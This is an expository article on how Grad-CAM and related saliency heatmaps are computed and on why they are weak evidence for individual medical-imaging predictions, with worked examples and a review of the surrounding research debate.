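# Limits of Grad-CAM and other saliency heatmaps as explanations of individual predictions

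## How Grad-CAM and related methods make a heatmap

A saliency method scores each part of an input by its importance to a machine-learning model's output. When the input is an image, software usually turns the scores into colours, red for high and blue for low, and lays them over the picture to make a heatmap. For example, if a model estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray, the heatmap might show a red patch over the lower left lung, and the model's developers may offer that patch as the reason for this patient's result. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (Fayaz, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a review of explanation techniques in medical imaging, takes a similar view, that highlighted tumours or lesions supply evidence for a model's decision and that users can check the model's reasoning against them.

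Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) is one popular saliency method among many. These methods produce similar-looking heatmaps from quite different calculations, so a finding about one often does not apply to another.

### Class scores, activation maps and gradients

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and computes one number, called a class score or logit, for each class, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". A final formula converts these scores into probabilities.

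Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which consist of layers of filters. A filter is a small grid of learned numbers that the network slides across its input, computing how well the input at each position matches the filter. The grid of responses from one filter is called an activation map, or channel. Filters in the first layers respond to edges and texture. Filters in later layers take earlier activation maps as input and respond to larger patterns, such as parts of objects. The maps usually get smaller in later layers, so one position in a late map covers a block of pixels. Between layers, the network applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

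A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that goes into a calculation. Each slope is how fast the result changes when that number changes a little. If the slope of a class score at some pixel is 3, raising the pixel's value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. Backpropagation computes all the slopes at once efficiently, starting from the class score and working back through the layers. Because the slopes describe the effects of tiny changes to the image, they do not measure how the score would change if someone removed a whole region.

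### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work at the last convolutional layer. They argue that its filters respond to class-specific content such as object parts, while its maps still keep track of position, which the layers after it throw away. The user first names a class $c$. Write $y^c$ for its class score, $A^k$ for the $k$-th activation map, $A^k_{ij}$ for the response at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ for the number of positions in a map. Each activation map gets one channel weight, the average of the class score's slopes over all positions in that map:

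$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the activation maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Take a toy network whose last layer has two channels of 2×2 positions. Suppose the slopes of the class score are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 in the first channel and −0.1, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.4 in the second. The averages, 0.5 and −0.25, are the channel weights. The rest is arithmetic at each position:

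| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weighted sum | Negatives set to zero | Divided by the largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the finished map at its true resolution. Software then enlarges it to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between neighbouring values with a smooth ramp, and applies a colour scale. The viewer sees a red patch with soft edges over the top left of the picture. The soft edges come from the enlargement, because the calculation produced only four cells. In VGG-16, which Selvaraju and colleagues used for many of their experiments, the map has 14×14 cells. They suggest that this coarseness is why one of their maps missed some thin bicycles.

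Two cells in the example end at zero for different reasons. At the top right, the only response comes from a channel that counts against the class. At the bottom right, both channels respond, and their contributions cancel. The heatmap gives both cells the same colour as a cell where no channel responded. Dividing the map by its largest value also removes information, because a faint peak then appears as red as a strong one.

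If the user chooses another class, only the weights change, not the activation maps. With weights of −0.2 and 0.5, the same two channels give 0 and 0.625 in the top row and 0.375 and 1 in the bottom row, so the red moves to the bottom right. A heatmap is class-specific if it can change with the chosen class in this way.

The averaging step looks arbitrary until one sees its origin. Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping or CAM, which works only for networks of a particular build. Those networks average each last-layer activation map down to a single number and then add the numbers up with learned weights $w_k^c$:

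$$y^c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j A^k_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The second form only swaps the order of the sums, but it shows why CAM is attractive. The term in the large brackets is a map whose average is the class score, so each position's value is exactly its share of the score. In a CAM network, all the slopes within a channel are equal, so averaging them loses nothing and Grad-CAM reproduces the CAM weights up to a constant. But many networks have further layers between the last activation maps and the class score. There the slopes can differ from position to position, averaging loses those differences, and the values in the map need not add up to the score. Selvaraju and colleagues call the channel weight a "partial linearization" of the remaining layers, which means it only approximates them.

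Setting negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU, was a design choice. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only features that raise the class score, and they reasoned that negative values probably belong to other objects in the picture. They tested alternatives on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where the task is to name the object and draw a box around it. They drew the box around the hottest area of the heatmap. The error was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. Taking the absolute value of every slope lowered the error a little further, to 58.19%, but they kept the signed slopes, partly because the other maps looked slightly worse. They therefore chose the method partly for how well its maps matched the outlines of objects and how the maps looked. These are sensible criteria for a tool that finds objects, but meeting them is weaker evidence that the map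 shows what the network used.

### The other methods

Most of the remaining methods produce a number for each pixel. Here $x$ is the image and $y^c(x)$ is its score for class $c$.

The plain gradient is the slope of the class score at each pixel:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x)=\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x}$$

For a colour image, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, explain, the usual practice is to keep the largest absolute slope among a pixel's red, green and blue values. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the pixel's own value:

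$$E_{\text{g}\times\text{i}}(x)=x\odot\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The idea comes from linear models, in which a coefficient times a value is that value's contribution to the result.

Both methods break down where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. This function climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so both methods assign $x$ no importance, even though $x$ accounts for the entire rise. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, often all black, to the actual image:

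$$E_{\text{IG},i}(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial y^c\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the method gives $x$ an importance of 1. The importances of all pixels add up to $y^c(x)-y^c(x')$, a property called completeness that Grad-CAM lacks. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 steps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, gives the same range and describes Integrated Gradients as still the most widely used method of its family.

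A drawback of integrated gradients is that any pixel whose value equals the baseline's gets a score of exactly zero, however the network uses it. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a photograph of a black beetle, where a black baseline leaves the middle of the beetle blank and marks bright background pixels instead. With the same baseline, the black areas of an X-ray, which represent air, would also score zero.

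SmoothGrad is a wrapper around another method $E$. It adds random noise $g_n$ to the image, computes a map for each of $N$ noisy copies, and averages the maps:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}E(x+g_n)$$

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Ordinary backpropagation lets a slope through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive on the way forward. Guided backpropagation adds a second condition and discards the slope if the slope is negative. With $z$ for the ReLU's input and $R$ for the slope that arrives from above, the slope it passes down is

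$$R_{\text{down}}=\mathbf{1}[z>0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[R>0]\cdot R$$

where each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The pictures are crisp and detailed, but they are no longer true gradients of the class score, and as Wang and colleagues point out, the method cannot identify anything that counted against the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found the guided backpropagation maps for the two classes nearly identical.

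They nevertheless liked the detail, and combined the two methods into Guided Grad-CAM:

$$E_{\text{GGC}}(x)=L^c_{\text{enlarged}}\odot E_{\text{GBP}}(x)$$

Here $L^c_{\text{enlarged}}$ is the Grad-CAM map at image size and $E_{\text{GBP}}$ is the guided backpropagation map. The first factor selects a region and the second adds the fine lines inside it. The product inherits the properties of both methods, so findings about Guided Grad-CAM do not necessarily apply to Grad-CAM.

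XRAI scores regions. Kapishnikov and colleagues had observed that Integrated Gradients can be unreliable for single pixels and steadier when summed over an area. Their procedure runs Integrated Gradients with a black and a white baseline, so that dark and bright pixels have the same chance to count. Separately, it cuts the image into segments at six different scales. It then builds up a mask $M$, adding at each turn the segment $s$ with the highest average importance over the pixels it would newly cover:

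$$\text{gain}(s)=\frac{\sum_{i\in s\setminus M}E_{\text{IG},i}}{\text{area}(s\setminus M)}$$

The heatmap ranks segments by the order in which they enter the mask. The segmentation uses only the image, so when an XRAI patch follows the border of an organ, its outline comes from edges in the image, and the model affects only its rank.

### Measuring how alike two heatmaps are

Researchers studying saliency methods often compare two heatmaps of the same image, for instance from two versions of a model, and measure their similarity numerically. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses several similarity measures, two of which are common throughout the field.

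The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares two pictures window by window. For matching windows $a$ and $b$ it combines their average brightness $\mu$, their variance $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ between them, with two small constants that prevent division by zero:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

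SSIM is the average score over all windows, and it is 1 for identical pictures. A window that is black in both pictures also scores 1, so two mostly black heatmaps can have a high SSIM even when their coloured parts differ.

Spearman's rank correlation ignores the size of the numbers and compares only their order. One ranks the $n$ positions in each map from lowest to highest, takes the difference $d$ between a position's two ranks, and computes (if there are no ties)

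$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and around 0 for unrelated maps. In the toy example, before negative values are set to zero, the two weighted sums rank the four positions in nearly opposite order and have a correlation of −0.8. Adebayo and colleagues compute the measure both with signs and on absolute values. If every sign in a map flips, the signed correlation with the original map is −1, but the correlation of absolute values is still 1.

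Selvaraju and colleagues had already used rank correlation to argue that Grad-CAM is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network used. For 2,510 photographs, they covered one patch at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the resulting map with the heatmaps. The average correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. This supports their claim that Grad-CAM did better, but its correlation was still weak, since a perfect match would score 1.

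### What the maps were for, and what authors claim from them

Selvaraju and colleagues offered Grad-CAM as a way to make existing networks more transparent without rebuilding or retraining them, both for developers looking for failures and for users deciding how far to trust a system. Their most practical example was a classifier they trained to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 search-engine images of each. It reached 82% accuracy on new images, but the heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the model had learned to use gender. The researchers confirmed this by counting the training images, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and by retraining the model on balanced images, which raised its accuracy to 90%.

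In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, a probability of about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They count this as robustness, which it is for a tool that locates objects. But it makes a heatmap harder to treat as the reason for a single prediction, because the map can correctly locate an object even when the network gives its class almost no probability.

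As early as 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues suggested that a network could show a doctor which part of a scan led to its recommendation. Current papers vary widely in how much they claim for heatmaps, and the claims sometimes vary within a single paper. Deenadayalan, Shantharajah and Ramu (2026), in *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification*, sort brain MRI slices into four stages of Alzheimer's disease and show Grad-CAM overlays for four correctly classified slices. In the abstract, they present the overlays as localising the evidence the network uses, but they are much more careful later in the paper. The map has 8×8 cells, each covering 16×16 pixels, which is too coarse to outline a hippocampus, the small structure whose shrinkage matters most to the diagnosis. They write that the maps are not evidence of clinical correctness and offer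 them as signs of "anatomically plausible selection, and claim nothing stronger". Even this claim covers only one training run. When they trained the model with three random seeds to test its stability, accuracy was between 0.29 and 0.53, compared with 0.96 in the headline result.

In *A computationally frugal open-source foundation model for thoracic disease detection*, McConnell, Vasudev and colleagues (2025) present TANGERINE, a model that learned from more than 98,000 chest CT scans and detects lung cancer among other diseases. They write that Grad-CAM enables them "to validate that the model bases its predictions on clinically relevant features" rather than on spurious correlations. They support this with example scans from three datasets in which the red area covers the tumour. But TANGERINE is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the scan into blocks and shares information between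 all of them. Selvaraju and colleagues' reason for trusting positions in the last convolutional layer does not automatically hold here, because the numbers stored for one block may reflect content from elsewhere in the scan.

McConnell and colleagues also considered heatmaps for other conditions, including calcified coronary arteries and bronchiectasis, a widening of the airways. The preliminary maps were visually ambiguous, which they attributed to the conditions being diffuse or subtle and to the lack of exact outlines for comparison. They left the maps out to avoid misleading anyone. The decision is understandable, but it makes the word "validate" harder to justify. If the model had relied on something irrelevant for those diseases, the maps might well have looked just as ambiguous, and nobody would have treated them as evidence against the model.

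## Importance to the model versus the reason for one prediction

McConnell and colleagues examined where TANGERINE's heatmaps fell to find out whether the model relies on relevant features in general. A doctor reading one scan wants to know why the model gave this result for this patient and whether to believe it. People use the word "important" for all of these things, so they can easily think a heatmap answers a question that it doesn't.

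### Three questions and a worked example

Model-level importance is how much a feature or region affects a model's outputs across many cases. Case-level attribution is how much each part of one input changed that input's score, relative to a stated comparison. A case-level justification is a reason that supports the prediction for a particular case and could also show that prediction to be wrong.

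*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) distinguishes feature attributions, which measure how much each feature supported or opposed one output, from global feature importance, which gives each feature a single score for the whole model. But it recommends attributions both for users who want to know why a model made a prediction and for those who want to confirm a decision. Confirming a decision requires a justification, which an attribution may not provide.

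Let $\phi_j(x;x')$ be the amount that feature $j$ contributed to the score of case $x$, relative to a comparison case $x'$. A common measure of model-level importance averages the size of these contributions over $n$ cases:

$$I_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\phi_j(x_i;x')\big|$$

There is no such formula for a justification, because whether something is a good reason depends on facts about the disease as well as on the model.

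Suppose a model scores patients as $3a+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are unrelated features that each measure a distance from the population average and have a standard deviation of 2. The average patient scores 0, and relative to that patient the features contribute $3a$ and $b$. Over the population, the contributions of $a$ are typically three times as large as those of $b$ and account for 36 of the 40 units of variance in the score, or 90%, so $a$ is by far the more important feature to the model.

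A patient with $a=0$ and $b=4$ is exactly average on $a$ and two standard deviations above average on $b$. The patient's score is 4, and all of it comes from $b$. It would be true to tell the patient's doctor that the model relies mainly on $a$, but that would not explain this patient's score.

The attribution also depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Its $a$ and $b$ | Its score | Difference due to $a$ | Difference due to $b$ |
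|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average patient | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| The same patient a year ago | −1, 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Another patient with the same score | 1, 1 | 4 | −3 | 3 |

Every row is correct. Feature $b$ explains why the patient scores above average, and $a$ explains why the score has risen since last year. The question "which feature caused the score?" has no single answer unless the person asking also says what to compare the score with.

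Some saliency methods measure a feature's importance to the model, while others measure its contribution to one prediction. For every patient, the plain gradient is 3 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, so it gives the model-level ranking. Gradient times input gives 0 and 4 for this patient, as does Integrated Gradients with the average patient as its baseline. Real image classifiers are not linear, and their gradients do vary from image to image. But the example shows that a method can compute a separate result for each patient without explaining that patient's prediction.

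Inferring the reason for one prediction from a feature's importance to the model gets harder when features interact. Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, built an artificial dataset from the function $x_1x_3-(1-x_3)x_1+x_2$, where $x_3$ is either 0 or 1. The function adds $x_1$ when $x_3$ is 1 and subtracts it when $x_3$ is 0. A value of $x_1=-2$ therefore lowers the total by 2 for a patient with $x_3=1$ and raises it by 2 for a patient with $x_3=0$. If half of the patients have $x_3=1$, the average slope for $x_1$ is zero, even though $x_1$ changes the total in almost every case.

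This arithmetic doesn't show whether $b$ is a good reason for the prediction. Suppose the model predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray. Feature $b$ might be the density of a patch of lung or the brightness of a label that the radiographer put in the corner of the film, and its contribution would be 4 either way. Only medical knowledge shows that the density is evidence of pneumonia and the label is not. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* relates this to a distinction in ethics between explanatory reasons, which account for why someone acted, and justificatory reasons, which bear on whether the act was right. A correct attribution gives at most an explanatory reason for the prediction.

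Justifying a treatment requires even more than justifying a diagnosis. In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) argue that a medical decision is justifiable to the patient only if it fits the patient's values and preferences and the patient can see that it does. A heatmap contains no information about the patient's values or preferences.

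### Testing a heatmap as a reason

Suppose a model gives a chest X-ray a high pneumonia score, and the Grad-CAM map has a red patch over the lower left lung. The patch would justify the score only if it came with a comparison, differed from the maps of patients with different evidence, showed what in the region affected the score, and could reveal a mistake.

Doctors often argue for one diagnosis over another, such as pneumonia rather than heart failure. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* suggests that physicians might find contrastive explanations particularly interesting, because these identify the most influential features and the values that would have changed the result. Grad-CAM does not provide this information. In a CAM network, where the map's values average to the class score, the implicit comparison is with last-layer activation maps that are zero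 everywhere, which need not correspond to any patient. In other networks, this interpretation is only approximate. Integrated Gradients uses an explicit baseline, but if that baseline is a black image, the map explains why the X-ray scored differently from a black image. A healthy person's X-ray would be a baseline closer to the doctor's question, but the map would then also attribute some of the score difference to posture and body shape.

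A reason should also change when the evidence changes. One patient may have a shadow in the lower left lung from pneumonia, and another may have one in the same place from an old scar. If both maps have the same red patch, the patch does not explain why one patient scored high and the other low. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic match*, propose a way to test an interpretation of a map. Someone who thinks that a map highlights a dog's tail should check whether similar maps of other images also highlight a tail, and whether images of other animals with tails produce similar maps. Their example of how an intuitive reading can fail is Rudin's photograph with nearly identical maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". A difference between two maps does not necessarily explain a difference in scores either, since a patch will also move if the patient stands a little further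 to the left.

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap shows only which part of the image influenced the prediction. In an X-ray, a red patch over the lower left lung also covers ribs, the edge of the heart, blood vessels, and sometimes a tube or a wire. *Designing Interpretable ML System to Enhance Trust in Healthcare* (Nasarian, Alizadehsani et al., 2023), a review of 74 publications, notes that the highlighted area may contain both useful and less useful information, and that it remains unclear whether an anomaly, a shape or a technical detail guided the decision. *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li et al., 2022) describes how physicians first locate features and identify what is wrong with them, then reason from those findings to possible diagnoses. A heatmap can help the viewer locate features, but the viewer still has to identify what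 is wrong with them and work out the diagnosis.

A highlighted patch may have counted for or against the disease, depending on the method. In Grad-CAM, red marks areas that counted, at least approximately, in favor of one class. The viewer must therefore know which class the software used, and the map doesn't show evidence against that class. The usual display of the plain gradient ignores signs, so a bright pixel in the map may be one where slightly brightening the input image would have lowered the pneumonia score.

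Finally, a reason should help to expose an error. Jin and colleagues formalize this as a requirement called informative plausibility. A right prediction should come with a plausible explanation, and a wrong one with an implausible explanation, so that doctors can use the explanation to decide whether to accept the prediction. This makes sense only if the explanation is also faithful, a requirement they call truthfulness and put first. They based their guidelines partly on a study in which 30 neurosurgeons used a prototype for grading brain tumours. They evaluated 16 common heatmap methods on two medical imaging tasks and concluded that the methods met neither requirement. Each patient had several kinds of scan, and part of the evaluation tested how the maps divided importance among them, so the result may not apply to a single X-ray.

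*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) reports a similar result for 16 methods. The result is more worrying because doctors in its user study tended to assume that the heatmap was completely faithful, and they accepted or rejected the model's suggestion according to how plausible the map looked. But plausibility did not indicate whether the decision was good. As Jin and colleagues point out, doctors may then reject a correct suggestion because its map looks strange. If developers also choose methods for their plausible maps, they may end up with methods that produce convincing maps for wrong predictions.

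### The argument against using explanations for individual patients

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, made an often-cited case against relying on explanations for individual patients. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, summarise its central claim: the techniques can be useful in the general case but not in the specific one, because users too often cannot decide whether a single explanation is sensible and have to fall back on "an unwarranted intuition". If one adds the points for which Cinà and colleagues cite the article in their other papers, and one premise that the summary leaves unstated, the argument goes roughly like this:

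1. An explanation helps with one patient only if the doctor can tell a sound explanation from an unsound one.
2. Some explanations are unsound. They are inaccurate, or they look plausible and prove spurious on closer inspection.
3. With a single case, users too often have no way of telling which kind they have.
4. They therefore rely on intuition, which favours explanations that match their expectations.
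5. So an explanation is a poor basis for trusting or rejecting one patient's result.

The argument holds even if most heatmaps are faithful. If 95% of them were faithful and nobody could recognise the other 5%, a doctor still could not use the heatmap to find the patients for whom the model had made a mistake.

*Fixing confirmation bias* illustrates the step about intuition with a clinician who uses a model to diagnose metabolic disorders and sees explanations that highlight fat in the liver. Cinà and colleagues suggest that the clinician, who knows fatty liver as a metabolic condition, may assume that the model has learned to detect it too. The map would look the same if the model had used some other property of that part of the image. Nasarian and colleagues call this problem the interpretability gap, in which people have to work out what an explanation means and tend to assume that the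 model used the feature they find important.

Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations may help describe how a model behaves in general, and auditing is a use of this kind. A developer with many cases does not have to judge by intuition whether any one map is sensible. For Selvaraju and colleagues' classifier for doctors and nurses, the heatmaps only supplied a hypothesis, which the researchers then checked by other means, so no single map had to be right. A doctor with one patient cannot retrain the model or count cases, and has to act on the map as it is.

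The argument does not establish the summary's claim that intuition misleads clinicians "too often". Experiments on clinicians' accuracy are needed to measure how often it does.

### The reply

In the 2025 article, Cinà and colleagues largely accept the third premise for images but reject it for electronic health records. They write that a pixel has no meaning by itself, and that when a map highlights an area in which a doctor recognises a kidney, nobody knows whether the model recognised a kidney too. In a health record, however, each feature has a name and a definition, so an explanation that singles out a patient's body mass index and glucose may be enough for the doctor to consider whether the output is sensible.

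Cinà and colleagues give a fuller version of this in *Semantic match*. Suppose a risk model marks systolic blood pressure, which any trained user understands, as the main factor raising a patient's risk. The doctor might agree that the value is alarming, or might know that it is a controllable side effect of medication and discount the risk score. This comes close to a case-level justification, because the doctor has something specific to disagree with. A clearly labelled attribution can still be unfaithful, though. Cinà and colleagues note that their argument establishes only which feature the importance belongs to, and leaves open whether the amount is sensible.

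A faithful explanation can also fail to expose an error. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) describes a neural network that produced a false positive from a patient's record. The explanation attributed the prediction to the patient being over 75, weighing more than 91.8 kg, and having a history of atrial fibrillation, kidney disease and stroke. These reasons were clinically valid, so a doctor who used the explanation to check the prediction would have found nothing wrong. If the label recorded whether an event occurred, a high risk estimate may have been reasonable even though the event did not happen to this patient. Clinicians also objected that it would take them significant time to work out how the features combined to make a patient high or low risk, a problem that clear feature names do not solve.

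The 2025 reply is weaker against the other premises. Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations can be unsound, but argue that every technology can fail and that users can learn to allow for this. They respond to the premise about intuition and bias by recommending training and comparing explanations to p-values, which many researchers misuse although nobody proposes abandoning significance tests. The comparison works better for records than for images. Researchers can be taught the correct reading of a p-value, but nobody knows the correct reading of a red patch over a lung until someone has tested what the patch responds to in that model.

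The reply also questions whether the individual and general cases are so separate. Doctors who check single explanations can report odd ones, which may reveal a fault that affects many patients. Doctors can also weigh an explanation against other evidence, as they already do when a CT scan suggests an infection but blood tests do not. If the explanation shows that the model saw no problem in a laboratory result that worries the doctor, the doctor has a good reason to distrust that prediction. This argument disputes the conclusion directly, though its example again comes from a patient record rather than an image.

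For images, *Fixing confirmation bias* replaces intuition with a measurement. One states a hypothesis $\theta$ in two parts: a condition $A$ that picks out cases, and a behaviour $B$ that the explanations should then show. Its validity is the proportion of the selected cases in which the explanation behaves as expected:

$$\mathrm{val}(\theta)=P(B\mid A)$$

For a model that classifies road scenes as safe or dangerous, $A$ might be "the photograph contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing" and $B$ might be "at least 80% of the importance falls on the crossing". Cinà and colleagues also measure how closely the explanations agree with each other and whether they separate the cases that fit the hypothesis from those that don't. In one experiment, they trained a convolutional network to decide whether a red shape is big or small compared with the shapes around it. One of their hypotheses was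 that, when the network is right, at least 10% of the importance falls on the red shape. They calculated importance with SHAP, which estimates each feature's contribution by varying which features the model receives.

This improves on guessing from one picture, but the hypothesis concerns location, and the task concerns size. A network that used only the red shape's position could give the shape just as much importance. To show that size mattered, the test would also have to vary size while holding everything else constant. Even then, a hypothesis that holds in 95% of cases describes many cases and doesn't show whether the next patient is among the other 5%.

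The reply makes weaker claims in its published version than in its preprint. The preprint, *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2022), calls explainable AI "our main tool against loss of control" and states that developers discard the vast majority of models before testing because explanations show them to be clinically implausible. The published article calls it "a useful tool" and says only that developers may discard models for this reason. Cinà worked part-time for Pacmed during the research. Amsterdam University Medical Center uses Pacmed's software to predict adverse outcomes after discharge from intensive care. The software displays feature attributions calculated from patient records, and the reply defends the use of attributions for this kind of data.

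### Explanations produced after the fact

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, distinguish interpretable models, whose prediction function is simple enough to understand, from black-box models that someone explains afterwards. In their account, the black box makes the prediction, and another algorithm fits a simpler function to its outputs. The fit cannot be perfect, or the two functions would be the same. The explanation is therefore not necessarily the actual reason for the prediction, or even causally related to it. Users who accept it gain what they call "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they understand the model better.

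LIME, which fits a simple model to a black box's outputs on altered copies of one input, matches this description well. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) applied it to three models that diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. The models' predictions had correlations above 0.99, but their LIME explanations had correlations below 0.26. The researchers conclude that the models used completely different parts of the image. They may be right, but the numbers would look the same if the models used similar regions and LIME approximated the models badly. The study used only one explanation method and scans from one site, so it cannot separate these possibilities. A doctor looking at one of the explanations also could not tell whether it showed what the model used or an error in LIME's approximation.

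Grad-CAM fits the description only loosely because it trains no second model. In a CAM network, the map before the ReLU divides up the class score exactly, so the objection that the explanation merely imitates the model does not apply. In other networks, the map is only an approximation, so the objection partly applies. In both cases, even an accurate map does not show what in the region contributed to the score.

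Babic and colleagues also require robustness, meaning that similar inputs should usually get similar explanations. A doctor would rightly question an explanation that changed greatly when only a few pixels did. But a good explanation of a prediction must also reflect changes in the output. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" in Selvaraju and colleagues' altered photograph was stable when the input barely changed, but it failed to reflect a complete change in the output.

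They doubt that such explanations help with accountability. An investigator who relies on an approximate account of a system's reasoning after a mistake may look in the wrong place, and modern systems often combine several black boxes, each with its own partial explanation. They also warn that users may build a misleading story from a credible explanation or become overconfident. If regulators required explanations, developers might have to avoid complex models that perform better, especially in image recognition. Like Ghassemi and colleagues, they make an exception for research, where people can use approximations to generate hypotheses and then test them.

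Instead, they want regulators to ask how a device performs when its intended users operate it, and they want more well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* makes a similar point with aspirin and statins, which doctors used because trials showed a benefit, even though they didn't understand how the drugs worked. A trial can justify using a model, and it gives a doctor some reason to believe any one of its results. But if the model is right for 90% of patients, the trial doesn't show which patients it gets wrong, and people hope to learn this from a heatmap. Cinà and colleagues reply that nobody has to choose between trials and explanations, which is true, but it doesn't show that explanations can identify the wrong results.

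Babic and colleagues also suggest letting users ask a model for its output on variations of the input, or with additional data, which comes closer to explaining an individual patient's prediction. For the patient with $a=0$ and $b=4$, a doctor could set $b$ to its average value and see the score fall from 4 to 0. The doctor would then know how much the score depends on $b$ being 4 rather than average. With an X-ray, someone would have to edit the shadow out of the lung, and the result would mean little unless the edited image still resembled the X-rays the model was trained on.

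## Why heatmaps look alike across patients

Researchers have published very similar heatmaps for patients with opposite results, and several steps in Grad-CAM's calculation make such maps likely.

### Published examples

In *Deep learning-enabled detection of hypoxic–ischemic encephalopathy after cardiac arrest in CT scans* (2024), Molinski, Kenda and colleagues trained networks to detect brain damage from lack of oxygen, using head CT scans of 168 patients who were comatose after a cardiac arrest. This damage darkens the brain's grey matter on a scan until it is hard to tell from the white matter. Radiologists found signs of severe damage in 88 scans and none in 80. The researchers aligned every scan to a standard template, used 134 scans for training and validation, and kept 34 for testing.

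Their best network was a DenseNet121, a common convolutional architecture, which took 100 slices from each scan as input. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a damaged brain higher than an undamaged one, was 94%. The researchers raised the probability threshold to avoid false alarms and reported a sensitivity of 59% and a specificity of 100%. These rates are consistent with a test set in which the network correctly classified 10 of 17 damaged brains and all 17 undamaged ones.

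Molinski and colleagues also made a Grad-CAM map for each patient. The maps mostly highlighted the basal ganglia (clusters of grey matter deep in the brain) and the sulci (the grooves in its surface). The researchers write that this was "quite analogous for all true-positive and true-negative cases". The exceptions were true positives with no visible sulci and very little contrast between grey and white matter, where the maps also highlighted other areas. When the model was wrong, the maps mostly marked areas outside the brain or along the edge where software had cut away the skull.

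In their discussion section, the researchers give a somewhat different account. When they overlaid the maps within each group, the maps for true positives focused more on deep grey matter and those for true negatives were more diffuse. False positives resembled true positives, and false negatives resembled true negatives. (The best networks had no false positives at the raised threshold, so the false-positive maps must come from other settings.) Both accounts could be right, since maps can share their main regions and differ in how far they spread, but the researchers compared them by eye and give no measure of similarity. If the second account is right, the maps followed the model's output, as faithful maps should, but a doctor could not use them to tell false positives from true positives.

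Averages over many patients are even harder to interpret. Li, Ung and Correia (2026), in *Small-Data Deep Learning for Alzheimer-Spectrum Classification from Structural MRI*, trained a model to tell 25 people with dementia from 124 with normal cognition. They averaged the Grad-CAM maps of the 22 people with dementia whom the model classified correctly. The average was highest around the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the middle of the brain, and they describe the individual maps as consistently concentrated there. But an average does not measure how consistent the individual maps are. If half the maps had a red patch on the left and half had one on the right, the average would have two patches, even though each map had only one.

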